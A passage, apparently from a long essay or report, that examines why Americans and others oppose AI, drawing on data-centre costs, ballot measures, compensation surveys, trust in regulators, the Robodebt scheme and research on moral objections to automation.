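Some of the remaining costs come from choices about taxes and charges. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a US research group, reports that tax breaks for data centres each year cost ten states more than $100 million each, and that Texas and Virginia each lose over $1 billion. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to reduce or end these tax breaks. Eight states passed such a bill, and only Maine abolished the tax breaks completely.

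| Side effect | Kind | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and fumes | Real externality | Better equipment, distance, limits on hours |
| Water from a scarce local source | Real externality | Other cooling, other sites |
| Greater risk of blackouts | Real externality | More plants, or cutting off data centres first |
| Dearer capacity | Pecuniary externality | More plants, or a separate auction |
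| New lines on everyone's bill | Choice about cost-sharing | Charging the data centre |
| Tax breaks | Choice about cost-sharing | Repeal |

Under the changed-institutions test, all of these complaints are mostly institutional, but they differ in how much has to change. Repealing a tax break takes one vote, whereas somebody has to spend money to make a site quiet, and a little noise will remain.

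Monitoring Analytics proposed the separate auction in the table. Data centres would first try to arrange their own power plants, and PJM would then buy capacity for the rest under 15-year contracts. In the invented example, the data centres would still pay $250 for each of their 5,000 MW, and everybody else would go back to paying $50. The computers and the electricity would be the same. The owners of cheap plants would lose $7.3 billion and would have a strong incentive to sell to the data centres instead, which the rules would have to prevent. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that in November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to put off its December auction until it took data centres out of the forecast.

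### What people believe about water and bills

Public opinion of these side effects became much worse during 2026. Kennedy (2026), in *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment*, compares Pew surveys from January and from late July and early August, the second with 10,548 adults. The shares who called data centres "mostly bad" were:

| Mostly bad for | January | August | Rise in points |
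|---|---|---|---|
| Life for people nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax income | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Half of the public blames data centres for higher electricity bills, and the evidence supports that view for some of them. The PJM grid region has about 66 million residents, roughly a fifth of the country, so many of the people who blame data centres live where nobody has shown that data centres raised prices. They may still be right, because most of the research stops in 2024 and other grids could also run short of power.

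Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that electricity prices rose in almost every state between 2019 and 2024 but fell in most of them after adjusting for inflation. They listed several reasons for the remaining increases, none of which was growth in demand. Customers see the unadjusted price on their bills and may mistakenly blame the increase on a large new data centre nearby. That explanation is much better founded in New Jersey, where average bills rose by 17% to 20% in a single year.

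Water shows a wider gap between worry and national measurements. Many opponents mentioned it first to Gallup and the University of Virginia. Yet Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that US data centres had evaporated about 17 billion gallons on site the previous year. That is 48 million gallons a day, or about 0.1% of the roughly 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems withdrew in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. This comparison slightly understates data centres' impact, because towns return much of their water to rivers as treated sewage and evaporated water is gone. It also leaves out the water power plants used to generate the data centres' electricity, which was about twelve times as much, and the industry has grown a great deal since 2023.

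Even several times 0.1% would be a small part of the nation's water, but the survey respondents were thinking about a data centre in their own area. Whether their worry is reasonable depends on the local river or aquifer and the kind of cooling. The national figure is good evidence that AI won't drain the country, but it doesn't show whether a farmer's well next to the site is at risk.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

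On November 3, 2026, many Americans could vote directly on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune's count, quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), was slightly higher at 45, of which the industry won one. Hatfield counts at least 38 places that voted to limit or ban data centres.

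The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that 325 people voted against the measure and 105 for it. The measure would have required an independent review and at least one public hearing for large projects, and a written justification from the city for each approval, but it would not have banned anything.

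Harwood's vote is weak evidence that its residents like data centres. Applied Digital was already building a multibillion-dollar one on farmland that the city council had rezoned in 2025, and the measure would not have affected that project. Residents had complained about noise, water, traffic, bills and the loss of the town's character. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the vote was not simply a referendum on data centres. Supporters of the measure told the Minot Daily News that a campaign against it had played a major role in its defeat.

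Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so 40 victories out of 41 do not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. The results also don't show why people voted as they did, since someone who wants the wells protected and someone who wants AI stopped would mark the same box. The votes do show that opposition goes beyond what people tell pollsters, because these voters could lose the jobs and tax revenue that a data centre might bring.

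### Whether money would end the complaint

If people complain because side effects fall unfairly on them, compensating them ought to settle the complaint. The University of Virginia tested this idea in its June 2026 survey. It asked the 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data centre to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government and that every resident would get a one-time tax rebate. It then asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project.

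The median answer was $10,000. The half of non-supporters who would accept that much or less, together with the people who were in favour from the start, would make up nearly 60% of the sample, enough to win a local vote. But 22% would accept only a sum above $1 million.

Wealthier people asked for more money. The median request was $10,000 for households with incomes under $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above $150,000. We would expect this if people were weighing the money against the nuisance, since $10,000 makes less difference to a rich family. If most people had been refusing on principle, income should have mattered less.

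Compensating a small town costs little compared with building a data centre. Paying $10,000 to each of Harwood's 940 residents would cost $9.4 million, well under 1% of a project worth several billion dollars. The university estimates the cost for a county of median size at $240 million. But such payments reach only the people near the site. Paying $10,000 to each of the 66 million people on the PJM grid would cost $660 billion, which nobody could afford, so higher capacity prices need a different remedy.

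The $10,000 is also far more than any measured effect on bills. At the $10 a month that the monitor's estimate implies, it would cover about 80 years of higher bills. So people who named that price wanted compensation for more than electricity. They may have included noise, water and the value of their house, or a dislike of AI that they were willing to put aside for enough money.

Respondents may instead have just picked a large round number. Nobody was going to pay them, so they lost nothing by naming a high figure. Someone who would settle for $3,000 might ask for $10,000, as people do when they sell a car. People also tend to demand much more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it, so someone who wants $10,000 to accept a data centre might refuse to contribute $500 to a fund to keep it away. Respondents could also have asked for too little, because it is easier to accept imagined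 noise than real noise at night.

The answers above $1 million are the hardest to interpret. Some of those people may object on principle and have given an absurd figure as a way of saying no. Others may really want that much money because a data centre would ruin a house they love, in which case they are objecting to a side effect. The survey had no question about what they would think of AI if the data centre were somewhere else, which would have separated the two groups.

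People who accept payment may also keep complaining. A man who takes $10,000 and votes yes to a data centre will still hear its fans, and he may resent the noise even if he thinks the bargain fair. Payment works best as a test of complaints about money. It works less well for noise, and it cannot show whether people would object to a silent data centre that had cost them nothing.

### When an offer of money lowers support

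Offering people money can even make them less willing to accept a hazard near their homes. In 1993, when the Swiss government was looking for a place to store radioactive waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of a village that was a likely site. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8% said they would accept the facility in their community. The interviewers then repeated the question, but added that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident, with sums ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500 a year. Support fell to 24.6%, and raising the offer to those who had refused changed almost nobody's mind.

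The economists think many villagers had agreed out of civic duty, since the waste existed and had to go somewhere. In their view, the offer of money led villagers to treat the decision as a sale, and the terms looked poor. Few people surveyed said the generous offer had made the store seem more dangerous, which was another possible explanation.

The Virginia survey could not have found this effect, because it offered money only to people who did not support a data centre, not to supporters who might have been put off by it. But fewer than one in five people in the sample favoured a local data centre. If the offer had driven away half of them, support would have fallen by less than 10 percentage points, while the people won over by the money could have added about 40 points.

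Payment also displaces less civic duty when the project is a data centre. Swiss villagers had used electricity from nuclear plants and could see the waste as a shared national problem. A data centre belongs to a private company that expects to profit from it, and few people feel obliged to host one. Residents may see payment from the company as ordinary courtesy. Still, the Swiss result is a reason not to treat every refusal as a request for more money. A rebate that looks like a bribe to the council could turn people against a project they had been prepared to tolerate.

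### The companies' promise to pay for power

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres' demand for energy and equipment. If the complaint about bills were mainly about who pays, a credible pledge should have reduced it.

The share of people who called data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose by 12 points between Pew's January survey, before the pledge, and its August survey, after it. Annenberg also found that opposition to local data centres grew from early spring to summer. The pledge clearly did not calm the public. It could still have slowed the growth of opposition slightly, since neither survey compared people who had heard of the pledge with people who had not.

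A more basic problem is that the companies could not yet keep their pledge on PJM, the country's largest grid, so people had good reason to doubt it. Bowring told Utility Dive that PJM's current rules make the pledge impossible to keep, because every buyer in the auction pays the same price. A company can pay for all the power it uses, as the data centres in the invented example did, and still raise other customers' bills. Four months after the pledge, the July auction added another $6.3 billion to the costs that the monitor attributes to data centres.

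The pledge therefore tested whether words would satisfy people, not whether lower bills would. New Jersey may offer a better test. Under a law passed in 2026, the state will, according to Lahvis and colleagues, begin reforms intended to make data centres bear more of the costs and risks of supplying them. If bills fall and opposition then falls relative to neighbouring states that keep the old rules, much of the complaint was about money. If bills fall and people still vote against the next data centre, they are objecting to something other than their bills.

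## Whether government can be trusted to manage it

New Jersey's reforms can satisfy only residents who expect the state to carry them out. A tax on AI companies or a law on licence fees has the same weakness, because a government has to write and enforce it. Some people think officials are too slow or know too little to regulate AI, while others think officials could regulate it but prefer to serve the industry. Some also fear the government's own use of AI, when police, immigration officers or benefit offices use it against people who cannot refuse.

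These complaints need different remedies. More money and expert staff would help a slow regulator, but they would not change the aims of one that serves the industry. A faster or more independent regulator would not necessarily help a woman the government's own software has wrongly accused of fraud.

### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Hardly anyone can examine an AI model and judge whether it is safe. Most people have to decide whether to trust those responsible for it instead, just as airline passengers who know nothing about engines have to judge the airline and its inspectors. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, call this social trust and define it as the willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, the environment or public health.

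Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested when such trust matters. They asked 91 university students to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge of it. Trust was strongly related to how the students judged risks and benefits when they knew little about a hazard, but there was no significant relationship when they knew it well.

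Trust may also explain why people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has few benefits, even though a dangerous technology can be very useful. When Siegrist and Cvetkovich adjusted for trust, the link between perceived risks and perceived benefits weakened. The students in their study may have based both ratings partly on how much they trusted the people in charge.

The study was small and could not show which opinion came first. A student who already thought nuclear power was dangerous might have distrusted its regulators for that reason. In a later review of the research, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) acknowledges that the importance of trust has often been disputed. But if the result holds for AI, some of the people who tell pollsters that AI is very risky are partly giving their opinion of the government and the companies. Better explanations of how AI works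 would do little to reassure them. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic similarly attributes public conflicts over risk in general to distrust rather than to ignorance or irrationality.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, the US Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to help the new industry grow and to keep it safe. These aims conflicted, because whenever the commission delayed a reactor for safety reasons, it also slowed the industry's growth.

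A study for the commission in 1957 estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Companies were unwilling to build reactors if they might have to pay for such an accident, so Congress limited the total compensation to $560 million, or 8% of the estimated damage. The people living nearby would have borne most of the remaining loss. When researchers updated the study in the mid-1960s, their estimates were worse, and the commission did not release the results until 1973.

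By then, some of the commission's own experts were losing confidence in it. At public hearings that began in 1972, several of its safety researchers expressed doubt that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as well as its rules assumed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for safety, while a separate agency developed nuclear technology.

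The split was close to a real changed-institutions test, because the reactors stayed the same while the regulator lost its duty to promote them. The split did not end the opposition, which grew after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some opponents evidently objected to the reactors whoever regulated them. But the institutions had changed less in practice than in law. The new commission inherited its regulatory staff from the old one, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. The accident also gave people a new reason to worry about the reactors themselves, so the effect of the split is hard to isolate.

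### What Europeans asked about modified crops

European law already required official approval for genetically modified (GM) crops when the first cargoes of American GM soya and maize arrived in the 1990s, but the rules did not prevent a public controversy. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) tried to find out why in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. Their project, known as PABE, used focus groups, which are small discussions led by a researcher.

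Teams in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom each recruited 11 groups of six to eleven strangers. Some groups met twice, so the 55 groups held 70 two-hour sessions between September 1998 and late 1999. Except in Germany, the recruits did not know beforehand that they would discuss GM crops. The groups talked about food and farming in general for about half an hour before the researcher brought up GM crops, briefly defined them and described some examples. In the last half hour, the groups discussed typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental organisation.

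Participants asked who had decided to develop GM crops and who would benefit from them. They also asked whether regulators had enough power to stand up to large companies, and who would answer for any unexpected harm. Most knew little about genetics, but they remembered how governments had handled earlier problems. They often mentioned BSE, or mad cow disease, which British ministers had insisted was no danger to people but had to admit in 1996 probably was. Participants regarded this as normal behaviour for such institutions. They didn't demand that the crops be free of risk, and were more disturbed when officials denied any uncertainty.

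Focus groups are useful for learning how people reason, because participants have to defend their opinions to strangers and, in two hours, have time to get past the first thing that comes to mind. This may be why the PABE groups talked so much about institutions, while few of the Americans who wrote a short answer for Pew mentioned companies. The same questions came up in all five countries, although the public controversy was much fiercer in some than in others, so participants were probably not just repeating what they had heard in the national news.

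The method cannot show how common each concern was, because the groups were not a representative sample and nobody counted votes. The researchers may also have prompted some of the talk about institutions by presenting the regulator's and company's arguments. They based much of their design on an earlier British study that emphasised people's experience of institutions, so they had reason to listen for such comments.

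Brian Wynne, one of the project's leaders, went further. According to Inf'OGM's *Perceptions publiques des OGM* (2002), he said the conflict came from the way institutions handled the technology, not from the technology itself. But some participants' questions don't fit that explanation, because they asked why anybody needed GM crops, and even a completely honest regulator might have had no good answer. A European survey from November 1999 also linked opposition to moral difficulties and a lack of real benefits, as Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues report in *Biotechnology and the European public*.

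### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match, the government asked the person to explain. When people did not reply or could not find payslips that were often several years old, the software divided their income evenly across the period.

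Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job and spends the second half on benefits. A year has 26 fortnights, so the software calculates that he earned $1,000 in each of them, including the 13 when he earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and that he loses 50 cents of it for every dollar he earns above $100. (The real rates were different.)

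| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, first half | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, second half | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | $500 | $50 |

The software concludes that the government has overpaid him by $450 in each of 13 fortnights:

$450 × 13 = $5,850

He owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or is irregular.

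The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, because the law required it to use what people had actually earned each fortnight. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that warned of the problem.

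The main fault was in the policy. The software divided correctly, and a clerk working by hand would have got the same $1,000. Officials chose to treat an average as proof of a debt and left people to disprove it. Most of the false debts would have been avoided if officials had kept the computers but required real pay records before demanding money, so the complaint was largely about how the government acted.

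But the software made the policy far more harmful. Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for pay records. The automated system could start 20,000 cases in a week, about 50 times the earlier rate, which made it practical to apply a bad policy to hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk might also have noticed that the man in the example had been unemployed, but the software applied the rule to everyone without checking.

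Robodebt didn't use AI in the modern sense, and its mistake was simple enough to explain to a judge in a few lines. Someone an AI system flags as a likely fraudster may find it much harder to work out what went wrong. Good rules could require officials to check each case but could not guarantee that the system's reasons would be clear.

Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that more American voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI in her poll. They were especially sceptical of large federal contracts with technology companies for law enforcement and immigration. The size of the contracts may have put some people off, so their answers may not reflect only a fear of the government's power.

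### Whom Americans trust to regulate AI

Krugman cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which only 7% of Americans trusted President Trump's leadership on regulating AI. Only 28% wanted the technology to move ahead at full speed, while the rest wanted to slow it down or stop it, at least for a time.

Trump does better when pollsters ask whether people approve of his record. In the same month, 19% of 1,007 likely voters approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved, according to *Trump and AI* (2026). In November, a Reuters-Ipsos poll put the figures at 26% and 56%, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Journal asked people to choose whom they trusted most, that may explain its lower figure, since someone who approved of Trump could still have chosen somebody else. When Fox News asked voters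 in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 11% chose the president.

Party loyalty explains only part of this. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest were unsure about the policy (42%), and 18% disapproved.

In the same poll, 76% of voters chose safety as their own priority for AI, and 12% chose innovation. Only 13% thought Trump prioritized safety, while 55% thought he prioritized innovation. Many voters therefore seem to think he has the wrong aims, not merely that he is incompetent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a science teacher in Utah who complained that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want".

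The distrust extends to other politicians. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either main party was better at handling AI. Yet about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many people therefore want the government to control AI but doubt that it will do this well.

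*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey experiment, found a similar combination of doubt and demand. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because people chose between whole proposals, the researchers could measure how much each feature influenced them without asking about it directly.

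People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preference for governments over technology firms as rule-makers was only about a quarter as large. The figures imply that safety won about 60% of the time when the two proposals had different aims, as they did in 57% of pairs. When the rule-makers differed, governments won only about 53% of the time. People in the United States, Britain, China and Germany preferred governments to firms, but Brazilians slightly preferred firms.

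People also preferred governments over technology firms to write the rules for AI in policing and war, where the government itself would use the technology. This may show less confidence in government than it seems to, because those were the only two options. When Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included independent experts, people trusted them more than either the government or the industry.

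Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's trust in government and their support for regulating AI. This need not contradict Siegrist and Cvetkovich, who found that trust strongly predicted how risky an unfamiliar hazard seemed, because Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who saw AI as similarly risky. If distrust makes AI seem more dangerous, and the danger makes people want regulation, that comparison would hide the effect. Distrust can also either raise or lower support for regulation, because one person who distrusts government may want strict laws that leave officials little choice, while another may want no new laws.

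Support for regulation was among the highest in the United States, but just as strong in China, which has a very different government. This also complicates an explanation by the New York Times columnist Michelle Goldberg. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes her as writing that one reason Americans dislike AI more than other people do is that they know their government is "too sclerotic to handle it". Americans may well doubt their government's competence, but they still support regulation.

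### The dispute over state AI laws

People who do not trust the federal government to regulate AI can turn to their state. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Many companies and some politicians want a single national standard to replace such laws.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

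The case for a single national set of rules is reasonable. If each state's law costs $200,000 a year to follow, a company operating in all 50 states pays $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford this, but a start-up with $5 million could not survive. Developers also rarely make a different model for each state, so a strict law in California can affect people in Texas who had no vote on it.

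Critics object that overriding state laws without replacing them would leave many uses of AI with few rules. In the railway dispute, Congress passed a federal law less than four months after the Supreme Court limited the power of the states. Congress has not passed a general AI law, although several bills are pending. If it passed a strong one, people who oppose an override because they fear having no protection would have less reason to complain, but those who think states should make their own decisions would still object.

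Voters disagree about who should be in charge of AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. The industry came first only because the 61% who preferred government were split among the states, Congress and the president.

### The complaint that government regulates too much

Few Americans say government already regulates AI too much. In early 2026, 8% said so, 26% said the amount was about right, and nearly all the rest said too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Even among Republicans, only 7% said too much. In October, Navigator Research found that 12% of Americans wanted less regulation of AI and 66% wanted more.

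Nuclear power gives this minority a serious argument. American utilities ordered a few more reactors between 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over, and 1978, but completed none of them. Slower growth in demand for electricity and high interest rates were partly responsible, but safety rules that changed during construction also added to the cost and delay. Utilities continued to burn coal, which killed people through air pollution, and no law required the nuclear regulator to count those deaths. A regulator has a reason to be too cautious when it is blamed for accidents but not for useful things that nobody builds.

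A legislature that regulates AI before anyone knows which uses are dangerous may restrict harmless uses and miss the most dangerous ones. But if it waits, companies and their customers may come to depend on a harmful product. A law that expires after a few years would reduce the first problem, but it would leave companies less certain about the rules.

The most influential argument in Washington concerns China. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that some people in the industry warn that new rules could slow American developers and put the country at a disadvantage. But in the December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China.

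*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. The 8% in the Annenberg survey therefore probably understates how many people would oppose a particular rule, because the survey question did not mention anything they might have to give up.

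## Objections to the technology itself

A competent and honest regulator would satisfy many people who complain about how governments handle AI, but not someone who thinks a machine should never comfort the dying, however well it does so. Psychologists have tried to count people with such unconditional objections by asking opponents of a technology whether great benefits and small risks would change their minds. Much of the debate over how to interpret the answers has concerned GM food.

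### Absolute opposition to modified food

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of Americans about the genetic engineering of plants and animals. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed it. Of those opponents, 366 (71% of opponents and 46% of the 803) agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers call these people absolutists.

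Participants also read short stories about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. In three of the four stories, readers were more disgusted when the eater did not know the food was modified. The researchers had not predicted this and suspect that readers thought the sellers had deceived their customers. If so, honest labels would remove some of the disgust.

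Absolute opposition is also common in Europe. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81% of opponents of such food in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France would prohibit it regardless of risks and benefits. These opponents were also less willing than others to eat it and more willing to campaign against it.

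Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, object that the question asks people to imagine something they consider impossible. Almost everyone would agree that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, because they cannot picture it without harm to children. Gray and Schein also reanalysed the 2013 survey and found that the belief that modified food is risky predicted support for legal restrictions more strongly among absolutists than among other opponents (standardised coefficients of 0.56 and 0.41). If absolutists ignored consequences, the link should have been weaker among them.

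The reanalysis is inconclusive because someone can think a practice harmful and also oppose allowing it whatever the benefits. People who object on moral grounds may also come to believe in risks that support their view, and a correlation cannot show whether the objection or the belief came first.

Changing the question is a better test. Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues (2019), in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, ran five studies and concluded that most supposed absolutists had misunderstood the question or could not answer it validly. When they clarified the question and screened out people who could not give a valid answer, the share of absolutists fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

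But the screening may have removed some of the most committed opponents. People who cannot imagine safe modified food, even for a survey, will probably not believe a regulator who tells them such food exists. Even if they have no moral objection to modified food, they will oppose it as firmly as people who do.

### The moralisation of AI

Some opponents of AI give the same kind of answer. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) begins by measuring moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI scored slightly higher than those about GM food and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Headlines are weak evidence of what the public thinks, and moral language can be aimed at an institution rather than the technology, as when a headline accuses a chatbot's maker of cheating authors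 out of payment.

In surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opponents were a minority for every use, ranging from 6% to 44%, but most of them said their opposition did not depend on the benefits or risks. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found such a majority among opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools, but not among opponents of the fourth use it studied.

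If 60% of opponents gave the absolute answer, these absolutists would make up 26% of the public for the least popular use of AI and under 4% for the most popular. In the 2013 survey on modified food, absolutists made up 46% of the sample, a larger share than all the opponents of any single use of AI. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory did the AI research, calls people who moralise AI a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

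Royzman and colleagues' criticism applies to these surveys too. Someone who has read about chatbots inventing court cases may be unable to imagine a reliable AI lawyer. The question also leaves out who would benefit. An illustrator who reads "great benefits" may picture them going to a software company, and she might answer differently if she expected a share. So when people refuse to consider benefits, that doesn't prove they would still object under different institutions.

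People who opposed one use of AI also tended to oppose the others. A single attitude explained their answers better than separate judgments about each use, and the researchers interpret that attitude as a general moral sentiment. General distrust of AI companies could produce the same pattern, since the same few companies supply many of the products. A survey could separate the two explanations by describing the same tools as made by a university or a charity.

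Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the word "AI" doesn't refer to one coherent thing, so protest against AI as a whole lacks a clear target. But people can have one attitude to a loose category, as many do to politicians, so the single attitude in the surveys may be real even if the technologies it covers have little in common.

People's later behaviour is the best evidence that they meant their answers. The researchers invited participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. For each standard deviation higher that people had scored on moralisation, they used AI 42% less. If someone with an average score used it ten times, someone one standard deviation higher would use it about six times, and someone two higher about three times.

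The scores predict behaviour in the task, but the reason for that behaviour may not have been moral. Someone who doubts AI's accuracy, or has had little practice with it, might both score high and prefer to grade alone.

The opponents who moralised AI most often gave practical reasons for their views. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that answering practical concerns may not be enough to win them over. Blix and Glimmer also look for causes beyond the reasons people state, but they point to social class rather than moral intuition. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from what people say in a single survey. They could interview people who say they oppose AI because it uses too much water, then interview them again after a local data centre has switched to a cooling system that uses almost none. If most of them still opposed AI but now gave a different reason, water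 was probably never their main objection.

### Jobs that people want to keep human

An experiment in *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) separates doubts about AI's abilities from objections that better technology would not remove. It surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating about ten. Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations when they considered AI with its current abilities, and 58% when they then imagined an AI that did the job better than people and at a lower cost.

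About 12% of occupations remained off limits, because people found their automation morally repugnant. These are some of the highest and lowest repugnance scores, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Occupation | Repugnance |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.9 |
| Childcare workers | 5.9 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.6 |
| Administrative judges and hearing officers | 5.6 |
| Athletes | 5.5 |
| Transportation planners | 2.4 |
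| File clerks | 2.2 |

Some of these jobs would lose their purpose if a machine did them. A robot could throw a javelin further than any athlete, but few people would care who built the winning robot. Chiang made a similar point about art. People outside the United States also object to automated childcare. Biały and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children or care for people.

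The rise from 30% to 58% supports neither side of the argument about institutions. Poor performance is a fault in the technology, and engineers can fix it without changing who owns AI. The experiment also did not test ownership or pay. Participants learned that the AI was cheaper but not who would keep the savings or what would happen to the workers.

If people accept automation in 58% of occupations and find it repugnant in another 12%, about 30% of occupations fall in neither group. People may object to automating those jobs because workers would lose income, which better performance would not restore. Friis and Riley could test this by adding a third description in which the workers kept their pay. The answer would matter for who gains from AI, because the occupations the public protects tend to pay more and employ more White people and women.

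People may also accept better AI less readily in practice than they say they would in a survey. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys, taken before and after the boom. AI improved greatly in between, yet the share of answers calling a use "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and acceptance fell in five of the seven situations studied. The real improvements came with news of scams and layoffs, which Friis and Riley's participants were not asked to imagine.

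Some people prefer a machine because they distrust other people. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were more willing to let AI enforce moral rules than make moral decisions. When the job was enforcement, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, but when it was making the decision, 52% said that moral questions need a human because they involve emotion and are complex or subjective. A tenant who suspects a housing officer of favouring his friends might welcome software that applies the rules to everyone, but still want a person to decide whether she deserves an exception.

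Researchers can also ask opponents what would change their minds. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether AI should do jobs such as teaching children or giving medical advice, then put this open question to them. Participants appealed to rules more often when they rejected a use than when they accepted it, and some of these rules were about the need for human empathy. The sample was small, but the question is close to the changed-institutions test because respondents can name a law, a payment or a better product as their condition for accepting AI.

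### What makes a use of AI unacceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues tried to predict which uses people would reject. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI, and 589 American adults each rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, 6.01, and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest, 1.31.

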